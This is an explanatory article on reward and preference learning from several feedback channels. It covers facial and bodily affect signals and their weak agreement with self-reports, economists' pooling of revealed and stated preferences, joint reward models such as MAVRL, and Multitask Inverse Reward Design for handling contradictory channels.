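People also scowl when they aren't angry. Suppose a person is angry 5% of the time, scowls in 30% of those moments, and scowls in 5% of all other moments because they are concentrating. Then only 24% of their scowls express anger. A coding assistant that treated each scowl as a complaint would mostly penalise itself when users were concentrating on hard problems.

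Facial expressions are still informative, though. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, and found that expressions predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of what people said they felt. The two findings are compatible because expressions can carry a lot of information across thousands of reactions and still be an unreliable guide to what one person feels at one moment. A learner would need a reliable guide to that person's feelings at that moment to conclude that their words are wrong.

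### How well do feelings, expressions and bodies agree?

Psychologists have studied this question directly, usually by having people watch emotional film clips and turn a dial to report how they feel from second to second, while researchers record their faces, heart rate or sweating. *The tie that binds?* (Mauss, Levenson and colleagues, 2005) called the evidence that these responses move together surprisingly limited. *Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the better studies that followed. A correlation of 0 means that two signals are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.

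| Comparison within the same person | Average correlation | Range across studies | Implied rate of opposite orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported feeling and expressive behaviour (5 US studies) | 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.74 | 34% |
| Reported feeling and bodily response (7 US studies) | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.43 | 41% |

The last column converts each average into the measure of disagreement used for choices and ratings, which is how often the two signals would put two random moments in opposite orders. The conversion assumes that both signals follow a bell-shaped distribution. Unrelated signals would disagree 50% of the time, so heart rate and similar measures are only modestly better than chance at identifying which of two moments a person would say felt better.

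As with ratings and picks, measurement error makes agreement look weaker than it is. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, for instance, the observed 0.28 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.4. But the averages are also biased in the other direction, because Mauss and colleagues converted all correlations to absolute values before averaging them. A study in which sweating rose with pleasure and one in which it fell would both count as agreement. In results they list for 56 Japanese adults, reported arousal and sweating during a film clip meant to cause anger had an average correlation of −0.07 when the researchers kept the signs and 0.62 when they dropped them. Preference learning needs the sign because it indicates whether more sweating means better or worse.

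People also differ widely in how closely their expressions match their feelings. In a 2023 study included in the review, Zerwas and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.49 between reported feeling and visible expression among 160 American women watching a film. For individual women, it ranged from −0.72 to 0.92. When the same women gave a stressful speech, the average fell to 0.17. A learner calibrated on the faces of relaxed viewers could therefore be badly wrong about someone under pressure.

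How to interpret the modest correlations depends on what an emotion is, which psychologists disagree about. On one view, an emotion is a single inner state that causes the feeling, the expression and the bodily response together, as when a charging bear triggers fear and the fear triggers the rest. Disagreement between the signals then suggests poor measurement or some interference. On the rival view, "fear" is a name people give to certain combinations of responses. These responses have partly separate causes, so disagreement between them is normal and may not need an explanation.

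Mauss and colleagues take a middle position, expecting some agreement that varies with the person, the emotion and the situation. According to *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, the rival view implies that researchers should give self-reports priority, because no facial or bodily pattern reliably identifies an emotion. Biases in self-reports would then matter more, since researchers would have nothing better to check the reports against.

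### Why a contradiction is hard to read

Even an accurate measurement can leave it unclear what the person wants. The body responds mainly to arousal, or how stirred up someone is, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. In a study by Rattel and colleagues of 44 Austrian students, bursts of sweating had a correlation of 0.57 with reported arousal but only 0.22 with how pleasant the students found the films. Unpleasant feelings can also affect the body in opposite ways. Hastings and colleagues found that adolescents' heart rates rose with anxiety and fell with feelings of depression. A racing heart during a horror film therefore doesn't show whether the viewer loved it or would never want to repeat it.

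Facial expressions are more closely related to pleasantness, but they are ambiguous in other ways. A scowl can express concentration, according to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, and wide eyes can mean anger or surprise. Error-related potentials are also ambiguous. The participants in the robot recordings responded to unexpected actions, so a robot that surprised someone by finding a better route might produce much the same response as one that made a mistake.

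People also control what they show. When Dan-Glauser and Gross told students to suppress their reactions to pictures, the agreement between feelings, faces and bodies fell. A mismatch between words and expression is often deliberate and part of the message. *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2026) classifies such mismatches to make virtual characters more realistic. Someone who says "how exciting" with a bored face is sarcastically expressing a negative opinion, so the face is the better guide to their attitude. Someone who gives harsh criticism with a warm smile means the criticism and is trying to spare the listener's feelings, so the words are the better guide. In a third kind of case, a person who wants to seem calm lets some distress slip through, and the face is again the better guide.

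The reaction may also have nothing to do with the item. A programmer whose messages to a coding assistant turn curt may be annoyed with a colleague, a deadline or their own bug. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the response right after a specific event, as in the robot recordings, but it is hard to link a frown to a particular part of a long chatbot answer.

Finally, a feeling and a judgment can differ even when both are accurate. Someone can want to read about a war and feel wretched while reading, and it would be a mistake to correct either the feeling or the judgment.

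Asking people how they feel can change their bodily response. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, researchers provoked participants during a maths task and asked only some of them to report their emotions. Among angry participants, those who reported their emotions had a smaller increase in the amount of blood the heart pumped, and their blood vessels narrowed instead of widening. Reporting made no significant difference among participants who felt ashamed. A study that collects verbal reports and heart rate together may therefore find a different level of agreement between feelings and bodily responses than exists when people aren't asked.

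### Separating decoder error from real conflict

If a decoder's error rate is known, it limits how much real conflict the data can establish. Suppose a decoder labels each reaction as positive or negative and is wrong at a rate e, while the decoded reactions contradict the person's statements at a rate d. The true rate of conflict between reaction and statement must be at least d − e, because decoder errors can account for at most a share e of the items. If the errors occur equally often with and without real conflict, the true rate is:

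c = (d − e) / (1 − 2e)

The table applies this to a decoder whose output contradicts the person 30% of the time. The error rates in the table cover the range that Kim, Shin and Lee report for most of their participants.

| Decoder error rate | Minimum real conflict | Estimated real conflict | Share of apparent conflicts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 10% | 17% | 44% |
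| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the best decoders in this range, three-quarters of these apparent conflicts are real, but with the worst, decoder errors alone could explain all of them. Real conflicts are also harder to find when they are rare. If people's reactions contradict their words only 5% of the time and the decoder is right 80% of the time, 83% of the apparent conflicts will be false alarms.

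The overall error rate can itself mislead, because the two kinds of mistake have different effects. When a person says that they are happy with something, only a negative reading looks like a conflict. What matters then is how often the decoder detects real displeasure (the hit rate, h) and how often it reports displeasure that is not there (the false-alarm rate, f). The estimate becomes:

c = (d − f) / (h − f)

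A decoder might detect 80% of the items that a person dislikes and give negative readings on 30% of the items that the person praises. A false-alarm rate of 10% would then imply that the person disliked about 29% of the praised items, while a rate of 30% would imply that they disliked none. A developer who knows only that the decoder is "80% accurate" cannot tell which case applies.

Repeating a measurement improves accuracy if the errors are independent. If each reading of a reaction is 80% accurate, the majority of three readings is right 90% of the time. Repetition does not correct a decoder that consistently misreads a particular person, which is a real possibility given how much people differ.

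The error rate also has to come from a relevant test. The EEG decoders' accuracy measures how well they detect that a robot made an error, not whether a person disliked what it did. Northeastern University notes that earlier studies of facial expressions relied on people acting out emotions. A decoder tested on acted expressions will probably make more mistakes on spontaneous ones, such as a frown at a laptop. The cleanest test would compare the decoder's output with the person's own reports, but researchers could not then use the same comparison to find out when those reports are wrong.

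### Legal limits in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also restricts the use of some of these signals. Since February 2025, it has banned using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it.

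The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat sentiment analysis of written text as outside the ban. An employer could therefore analyse the wording of messages to a coding assistant for signs of frustration, subject to other laws, such as data protection law, but could not use a webcam to detect it. The ban probably also covers paid annotators who compare chatbot answers, since they are at work. A developer in the EU could then collect their choices and comments, but could not analyse their faces to check whether they were sincere.

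## When is it right to pool the channels into one estimate?

Pooling is right when the channels reflect the same underlying preference, their errors are independent, and the learner has a roughly accurate model of how people produce each kind of feedback. The pooled estimate is then more precise than an estimate from any single channel. If those conditions fail, the calculation still produces an estimate, with no sign that anything is wrong. In the standard version, a learner that pools two contradictory channels becomes more certain than it would be with either one alone. Economists have dealt with this problem for decades when combining survey answers with real purchases, and they often test whether the two sources match before relying on a pooled estimate. In preference learning, the main evidence for pooling comes from simulations designed so that most of the conditions held.

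### Multiplying the likelihoods

Under Bayes' rule, a learner updates its belief in a hypothesis by multiplying it by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Let r be a hypothesis about what the person wants, and let c, v and a be a choice, a verbal report and an affect signal. Then:

P(r | c, v, a) ∝ P(r) × P(c, v, a | r)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the learner afterwards rescales its beliefs to add up to 1. The last term is hard to specify, since it is the probability of a whole combination of feedback. Pooling replaces it with a product that has one likelihood model for each channel:

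P(c, v, a | r) = P(c | r) × P(v | r) × P(a | r)

This step is valid only if the channels are independent given the reward, meaning that if the learner already knew exactly what the person wanted, one channel would not help it predict another. Someone can give a good film five stars and also smile at it without violating this assumption, because their liking for the film explains both. A bad mood violates it because it can make someone scowl at a good answer and also rate it harshly, so the two signals share an error.

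To see how the product works, suppose Alice says she wants toast but keeps choosing cake. The learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses: Alice scores toast one point above cake, or cake one point above toast. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β, which can vary by channel to allow for differences in reliability. At β = 0 the feedback is random, and at higher values it follows the scores more closely.

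If β is 2 for Alice's remarks, her remark in favour of toast is about 7.4 times (e²) as probable under the toast hypothesis as under the cake hypothesis. If β is 1 for her lunches, each choice of cake is about 2.7 times (e¹) as probable under the cake hypothesis as under the toast hypothesis. One remark and two cakes therefore cancel exactly. After one remark and ten cakes, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 that she prefers cake.

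Those odds are justified only if the ten lunches are ten separate pieces of evidence. If Alice took the cake each time because it was next to the till, the lunches share a cause and should get much less weight. Choices usually far outnumber verbal reports, so if a learner ignores shared causes, its estimate will tend to match the choices even when the reports contradict them.

### A likelihood model for each channel

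The product needs a formula for every channel. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe, which treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody presented the options explicitly. The designer specifies what the options were and which outcome each one stands for. The probability that the person gives feedback c is then:

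P(c | r) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the score of the outcome that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

A person who switches off a robot, for instance, is choosing to have it stay where it is rather than carry on. An instruction is also a choice, made from the things the person could have said. A robot that stands still complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues also cite evidence that people praise or punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, and so treat a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual behaviour. By the same logic, a thumbs-down for a decent answer might mean only that the user has come to expect better ones.

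A person's choice of channel can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues propose that when a person switches a robot off instead of correcting it, the robot should infer that a correction was less appropriate. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

Ratings need a formula that turns a continuous score into a few categories. *MAVRL*, the Bayesian method for learning from several types of feedback, uses an ordered logit model. It adds random noise to the item's score and compares the result with a series of cutpoints, which mark the boundaries between one star and two, two and three, and so on. The probability of rating k is:

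P(rating = k) = F(cutpoint k − r) − F(cutpoint k−1 − r)

F is the logistic curve, F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and the outermost cutpoints are minus and plus infinity. With cutpoints at −3, −1, 1 and 3, an item with a score of 2 gets four stars 46% of the time, five stars 27% and three stars 22%. If a generous person's cutpoints were all two points lower, the same item would get five stars 73% of the time. A learner that estimates cutpoints for each person can allow for these rating habits, which varied widely among the painting experts.

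The ordered model also handles ties sensibly, which made up much of the inconsistency that Bansal and colleagues measured. It lets two answers with the same rating have different scores, so a comparison between them adds information to the pooled estimate.

### How a conflict can increase confidence

With bell-shaped errors, the arithmetic becomes simple. Suppose that a person's verbal report implies a score of +2 for an item, with a variance of 1, and that the same person's clicks imply −1, with a variance of 0.25. If the learner has no other information, Bayes' rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

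pooled mean = (2/1 + (−1)/0.25) / (1/1 + 1/0.25) = −2/5 = −0.4

pooled variance = 1 / (1/1 + 1/0.25) = 1/5 = 0.2

The clicks get 80% of the weight because their variance is smaller. The pooled variance is lower than either channel's and depends only on those two variances, so it is the same however far apart the two estimates are. The table shows the result for three different reports.

| Verbal report | Clicks | Pooled mean | Pooled variance | Gap in standard errors |
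|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| +2 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| +20 | −1 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

The learner is equally confident in all three cases, although in the last one the two channels have almost nothing in common.

A conflict can still make the learner less sure whether the person likes the item at all. The report alone implies a 98% chance that the true score is positive, and the clicks alone imply a 98% chance that it is negative. After pooling, the chance that it is negative is 81%. Confidence in the sign drops only because the pooled mean is close to zero. The learner has become more certain about the score itself, and the 95% range for the score, from about −1.3 to 0.5, excludes the reported +2. If one channel is wrong, the best estimate is the other channel's, +2 or −1, rather than the pooled −0.4.

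The last column of the table comes from a simple check that a learner can run before pooling. If both channels measure the same score with independent errors, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances. The gap in standard errors is therefore:

(2 − (−1)) / √(1 + 0.25) = 3 / 1.12 ≈ 2.7

Noise alone would produce a gap at least this large about 0.7% of the time, so the learner has good reason to doubt that the two channels measure the same thing with the assumed errors. One such gap is weaker evidence when a system runs the check often, because noise alone would produce about 7,300 of them among a million pairs of estimates.

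A large gap also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. If the report's variance were really 4, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, and it would be fine to pool the channels, giving a mean of about −0.8. Some methods widen the uncertainty when channels conflict, but with simple pooling the designer has to get the variances right. One person's signals about one item are not enough to estimate them, so the designer needs data on many items.

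### How economists combine statements and behaviour

Economists have long combined data on purchases with hypothetical choices from surveys to forecast demand for trains, cars and fishing trips. Purchases involve real money, but there is no purchase data for products that don't exist yet, and price and quality often rise together in real markets, which makes their effects hard to separate. A survey can vary price and quality independently, but respondents don't have to pay for what they choose.

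Economists adjust for noise before comparing the sources. Swait and Louviere (1993) point out in *The Role of the Scale Parameter...* that the standard choice models express utility in units that depend on the amount of random error. Two sources with different noise levels will therefore give coefficients of different sizes, even if the underlying preferences are identical.

Suppose that travellers choose the train over the bus 95% of the time and the bus over the car 73% of the time, while in a survey the figures are 82% and 62%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gaps are about 3 and 1 for behaviour, and about 1.5 and 0.5 for the survey. Both gaps are half as large in the survey, as they would be if people had the same preferences but answered more noisily. Multiplying the behavioural gaps by a scale factor of 0.5 removes the disagreement. If one gap had halved and the other had doubled,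 no single factor could have made the two sources agree.

The usual joint model therefore gives each source its own scale and assumes that the importance of attributes such as time and cost is the same in both. A likelihood-ratio test then checks this assumption. The economist fits the two sources separately, then jointly, and measures how much worse the joint model fits:

test statistic = 2 × (L_behaviour + L_survey − L_joint)

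Each L is a log-likelihood, which is higher when a model fits better. A large statistic means that forcing the sources to share parameters worsens the fit by more than chance would explain. The economist can then estimate separate parameters for each source on the attributes that fail the test and continue to pool the rest.

### A railway example

In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied the joint model to a route served by trains, express buses and private cars. The rail operator wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by running more of its popular high-grade trains. The researchers recorded how travellers had made their trip and asked them to rank the options under hypothetical changes, such as faster trains. The joint model included extra terms for biases specific to the survey.

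Business travellers' actual choices implied that they would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour, but the survey answers implied about 400 yen. The joint model's estimate was 560 yen. The estimated scale factor was not significantly different from 1, so a difference in noise does not explain the gap.

Morikawa and colleagues do not report a test of whether the two sources share the same trade-offs, but their published log-likelihoods are enough to calculate one. The joint model has three fewer parameters than the separate models, so the 5% threshold is 7.8. The statistic is 2 × (−149.25 − 271.18 + 427.59) = 14.3, so the test rejects pooling all the trade-offs. It overstates the evidence, however, because the survey model used 434 answers from about 114 people, and answers from the same person are not independent.

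The mismatch may also come from differences between the groups studied. The survey model covered only bus and car passengers, while the data on actual choices included rail passengers, who may value their time more. Most models of this kind estimate the preferences of a population, so a failed test does not necessarily mean that individuals contradict themselves.

According to *Combining RP and SP data*, a popular shortcut for estimating the scale factor wrongly treats a person's repeated survey answers as independent. Morikawa and colleagues note that if a person's errors are correlated across the two data sources, the joint estimates still converge on the right values as data accumulate, but the usual standard errors are wrong. A learner that ignores correlated errors may therefore produce a reasonable estimate with the wrong level of confidence.

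### What a failed test means

Economists often find that survey-based and behaviour-based values roughly agree on average but fail a strict test of equality. *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?* (Azevedo, Herriges and Kling, 2000) cites a review of 616 comparisons between the two types of value for essentially the same good. The ratio was generally close to 1, but it ranged from 0.005 to more than 10. For their own study, Azevedo and colleagues used a survey that asked Iowa residents how many trips they had made to wetlands and how many they would have made at a higher cost. The researchers consistently rejected the hypothesis that both sets of answers reflected the same preferences.

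Azevedo and colleagues stress that how readers interpret such a result depends on what they already believe. Economists who trust behaviour see it as evidence against surveys. Those who trust surveys reply that behavioural estimates have weaknesses too, because researchers have to guess what a trip cost each visitor, including the value of the visitor's time. A third group expects the sources to differ and combines them anyway, arguing that each can correct the other's faults.

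The argument for combining sources that fail the test is strongest when their biases point in opposite directions, but the biases cancel only if each source's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its bias. In the example with the clicks and the report, the clicks have four times the report's weight, so the report would need an opposite bias four times as large as the clicks' bias to cancel it.

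The weight each channel gets in a pooled estimate can depend on technical decisions. Whitehead and Lew (2016), in *Estimating Recreation Benefits through Joint Estimation*, combined data on 204 Alaskan anglers' actual fishing trips with each angler's answers to four hypothetical questions. The anglers appeared far less sensitive to cost in the survey than in their actual trips. One joint model gave estimates close to those from the actual trips, while in another the survey largely determined the estimated effects of catching more fish.

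Whitehead and Lew replaced each angler's trips with the site that person visited most, counted four times, to keep the 2,245 actual trips from outweighing the survey. This balanced the two sources, but it may have made the anglers' behaviour look less random than it was. A developer with thousands of clicks and a single survey answer per user faces a more extreme version of the same imbalance.

The likelihood-ratio test can also miss serious problems. *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) tests whether pooled models recover the known preferences of simulated buyers. It focuses mainly on omitted information. For example, stylish cars may cost more and sell well, so a model without data on style will underestimate how much buyers dislike high prices. Pooling with survey data could improve the estimates or make them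 worse, depending on the biases in each source.

The test failed to detect biases that shifted both sources by the same amount in the same direction. It could also wrongly reject pooling when all the purchases came from a few product ranges, as is typical of car sales data. Helveston and colleagues therefore recommend considering the test result together with how each source arose and how much each contributes to the estimate.

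*Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) extends joint models of choices and survey scenarios to include travellers' subjective ratings of a service. It treats these ratings as indicators of hidden qualities that influence the travellers' choices. The same structure could in principle include an affect signal, as long as someone can specify how the signal depends on what the person wants.

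### Averaging separate reward models

A simpler way to pool is to train a separate reward model on each type of feedback and average their scores. Metz and colleagues tested this with six types of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and driving tasks. The six types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of poor behaviour, and two types of feedback about groups of similar situations. They generated the feedback from a known reward function, with adjustable noise.

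Feedback about groups of situations generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. The types of feedback also differed in how much noise affected them, so a learner that assumes every channel is equally reliable will misjudge some of them.

Averaging all six reward models had mixed results. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average matched the best single feedback type, which is useful because a developer may not know in advance which type that is. With Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it performed no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse. Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to reward models with less uncertain scores, but they caution that the uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated. Preliminary experiments suggested that combining a selection of feedback types worked better than combining all six.

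### One reward function for every channel

*MAVRL* fits one shared neural network to all the feedback instead of averaging separate models. The network gives each action in each situation a mean score and a variance. The method draws scores from these distributions, calculates how probable the observed feedback would be given those scores, and adjusts the network to make that feedback more probable. It adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

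*MAVRL* tests four types of feedback: comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops, in which a person halts the robot. Its likelihood model for stops assumes that people become more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate. The method needs no hand-set weights for the channels, but someone still has to specify or estimate how noisy each channel is, and those noise levels largely determine each channel's influence.

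The joint model did better than averaging separate reward models in all four environments where the researchers compared them. A score of 0 is the performance of a robot that acts at random, and 100 is about what a robot can achieve when it trains on the true reward function. Averaging scored 94, 55 and 47 in three small grid worlds and 60 in a simulated moon landing. In the main experiments, the joint model scored 100, 100, 95 and 94. The researchers think averaging does worse because separately trained models produce scores on different scales, like the economists' unadjusted coefficients.

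Part of the joint model's advantage over single channels came from having more feedback in total. When every version received the same amount, the results in the grid worlds were less favourable to the joint model.

| Grid world | Best single type | Demonstrations and ratings | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse reward | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 | 52.9 |
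| Trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 55.5 | 46.3 |

Combining all four channels did not clearly beat the best single channel in any of the grids, and in the trap grid it did much worse. Demonstrations and ratings worked very well together in two of the grids, because a demonstration shows a good route but leaves the rest of the grid unexplored, while ratings reliably identify the goal. On a fixed budget, which channels are used can therefore matter more than how many.

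### What happens when one channel is unreliable

*MAVRL* also tested what happens when the likelihood models are wrong. It made one type of feedback much less reliable without telling the learner. For comparisons, the learner assumed that β was 5, so that a person would pick an option with a one-point lead 99% of the time. The simulated person actually had a β of 0.01 and picked almost at random. The table shows how much of its original performance the joint model kept.

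| Corrupted feedback | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four types | 43% | 50% | 56% |

The joint model kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable. Models that relied on a single corrupted channel usually did far worse. With comparisons alone, for example, performance in the sparse grid fell to 25% of its original level. Pooling helped here because the reliable channels compensated for the unreliable one.

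Unreliable demonstrations were much more damaging than the other types. In the cliff and sparse grids, they cut performance to between 38% and 50%, about as much as corrupting all four types at once. Each percentage comes from only ten runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the contrast with the other types is large.

A likely reason is that the learner draws very strong conclusions from demonstrations. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how far different types of feedback narrow down the possible reward functions. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them down most, because each one implies that the person rejected many alternative actions, while a comparison rules out only the reward functions that favour the other option. With unlimited data, comparisons became the most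 informative. The *MAVRL* learner had one demonstration in each grid and treated every step as a nearly perfect choice, so when the steps were close to random, it drew many wrong conclusions at once.

The more weight a pooled estimate gives a channel, the more an error in that channel moves the estimate. In the example with the clicks and the report, an error of one point in the clicks moves the pooled mean by 0.8, while an equal error in the report moves it by only 0.2. Developers should therefore check most carefully the channel to which their model gives the most weight.

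Both studies used simulated feedback, which limits what they show about people. Each simulated person had one fixed reward function, and every type of feedback depended on it, with separately generated errors. This design guaranteed two of the main conditions for pooling. The corruption test made channels noisier or changed how readily the simulated person intervened, but it did not give several channels the same bias. Neither study included affect signals. *MAVRL* acknowledges that real feedback may be biased, inconsistent or dependent on context.

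The scores also measure how well a robot performs, not how accurately the learner understands the person. Metz and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid could perform almost as well as an expert even when its learned reward function correlated only weakly with the true one.

### Correlated errors and shared bias

Even moderate correlation between errors can remove the benefit of pooling. In the example, the report has a variance of 1 and the clicks have a variance of 0.25. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combination gives the report no weight. A learner that assumes the errors are independent gives it 20% of the weight. It calculates a variance of 0.2 for the pooled estimate, but the true variance is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from using only the clicks.

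A bias that channels share is harder to detect than one confined to a single channel. If a confident writing style makes people both pick an answer more often and rate it a point too high, the channels will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the bias. More feedback of the same kind narrows the learner's uncertainty around the wrong score. Detecting the bias requires evidence from outside the affected channels, such as a check of whether the answer was correct.

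If the designer knows the cause of a shared error, they can include it in the likelihood models. For instance, a model of clicks on a news feed can allow for the position of each story, so that a click on the top headline counts for less than a click on one further down. Pooling then only requires the remaining errors to be independent.

Once a film site has estimated how a viewer uses the star scale, it could reasonably pool that viewer's ratings with choices the viewer made between films weeks later. Passing influences such as mood would rarely affect both the ratings and the choices, and the site could test the gap between them. A written review and its sentiment score would not be independent, because the score is computed from the review's words.

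## What should a learner believe when two channels confidently contradict each other?

When two channels confidently contradict each other, a learner should usually become less certain about the disputed point, keep whatever the channels agree on, and avoid actions it cannot undo. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue for this approach because at least one of the confident inferences must be wrong, and the learner often cannot tell which. When it cannot tell, it has no good reason to adopt either conclusion, and even less reason to become more confident, as it would under a simple pooling rule. The evidence for this approach comes mostly from small simulations and robot arms, and its drawbacks are delay and extra questions.

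A contradiction can also arise by chance. If two channels are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, they will contradict each other on about 4% of items (2 × 0.98 × 0.02). When confident contradictions are much more common than that, at least one likelihood model is probably misspecified. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes a general check that forms a belief without one source, then adds that source and measures how far the belief moves.

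### Four flights

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that books a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice said she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she usually preferred cheaper ones. The weights inferred from her words are −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, while those inferred from her past choices are −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Under the weights from her words, the $2 flight scores −1 × 2 − 9 × 5 = −47.

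| Flight | Words [−1, −9] | Past choices [−9, −1] | Equal average [−5, −5] | Weights [−4, −6] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 | −58 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** | −38 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | **−36** |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 | −42 |

Averaging the two channels' weights equally selects the $2 flight, which neither channel ranks first. Shifting the averaged weights slightly, to [−4, −6], selects the $6 flight instead. An assistant that stores only the average has no record that the channels disagreed, so it has no reason to ask Alice about it.

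The weights are easier to interpret as the price of an hour. Alice's words imply that she would pay $9 to save an hour, her past choices imply about 11 cents, and the average of the weights implies $1. The $1 flight is best if an hour is worth less than 25 cents to her, the $2 flight between 25 cents and $1.33, the $6 flight between $1.33 and $3, and the $9 flight above $3. Any of the four could be right, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to keep considering all of them and check with Alice before booking.

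If the assistant had to book at once, being uncertain between the two sets of weights would lead to the same booking as averaging them, because when scores are weighted sums, a flight's average score equals its score under the average weights. If the two sets are equally likely, the $2 flight is the best choice. It falls 29 points short of the best option if Alice's words are right and 5 points short if her choices are right, an average loss of 17, while the other flights lose 22 or 32 points on average. Staying uncertain helps only if the assistant can ask first or keep its options open. A reliable answer from Alice would avoid the average loss of 17 points, so a question is worthwhile if the time and annoyance matter less to her than that.

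Some probability distributions include every possibility but give almost no probability to either channel being right. One baseline treats the two sets of weights as noisy readings of the true weights, with bell-shaped errors. With the noise level that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use in their experiments, the belief centres on [−5, −5] with a standard deviation of about 0.7 for each weight. The $2 flight then has a 92% chance of being best and the $6 flight 8%. The chance that either channel's favourite is best is about four in a million.

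### What should the wider belief include?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four desiderata for the combined belief. One is that it should allow for each weight being wrong separately. Alice's words might give the right weight for money and her choices the right weight for time, so the belief should include every combination of the two inputs' weights. Here that adds [−1, −1] and [−9, −9] to the original pairs. The number of combinations doubles with every disputed weight, so twenty give over a million.

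It should also include the trade-offs in between. Mixing and matching alone doesn't add these, because both of the added combinations favour the $2 flight and none of the four favours the $6 one.

The learner's belief should still help it decide what to do. If both inputs lead a household robot to wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap. In the strongest version of this requirement, the learner treats any aspect of behaviour on which the inputs agree as settled, even if they conflict elsewhere. The weakest version applies only when the two inputs and all their mix-and-match combinations lead to the same behaviour.

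Finally, the belief should give roughly equal weight to the behaviours favoured by the two inputs. Averaging fails to do this because the scale of a reward function is often arbitrary. Multiplying the weights from Alice's words by ten gives [−10, −90], which ranks the flights as before. But averaging those weights with [−9, −1] leads to choosing the $9 flight.

A learner that allows for separate errors in its two inputs has to doubt conclusions that follow from both, but it has to trust those conclusions for its beliefs to be informative. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this trust is harmful when both inputs favour the same undesirable behaviour.

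They also compare the problem with combining the preferences of different people. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem supports a weighted sum of several people's utilities if each utility is correct. Two friends who want different restaurants can both be right about what they want, so a compromise serves them. When two channels contradict each other about one person, at least one is wrong, and a compromise may be something the person never wanted.

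### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. It assumes that each input reward produces nearly optimal behaviour for some task in the current environment. To generate one plausible reward function, it takes three steps:

1. Draw a proportion b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a set of runs, each of which follows the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise. The simulated agent nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest, but picks almost at random between actions of similar value.
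3. Find one reward function that would lead such an agent to behave, on average, like the whole set. This step is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

Repeating the steps with new proportions produces many reward functions, and together they make up the belief.

"Behave like the whole set" has an exact meaning. Let F(θ) be the average amount of each feature, such as dollars, hours or cakes, that results from following reward θ. Every inferred reward θ* then satisfies:

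F(θ*) = α F(θ₁) + (1 − α) F(θ₂)

Here α is between 0 and 1 and reflects the mix of runs. If both inputs lead to the same amount of some feature, so does every reward in the belief, so MIRD meets the strongest version of the informativeness requirement. It is also balanced when it draws b symmetrically.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the equation implies that the true value of the mixed behaviour lies between the true values of following each input. Acting on any reward in the belief is therefore no worse, on average, than following the worse of the two inputs.

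Averaging the weights does not provide this protection. Suppose the $1 and $9 flights include a checked bag and the $2 flight doesn't, and Alice badly needs the bag, but neither channel showed this. Averaging selects the $2 flight, which is worse for her than the top-ranked flight under either channel. MIRD avoids this mistake because nearly all its simulated trips include a bag.

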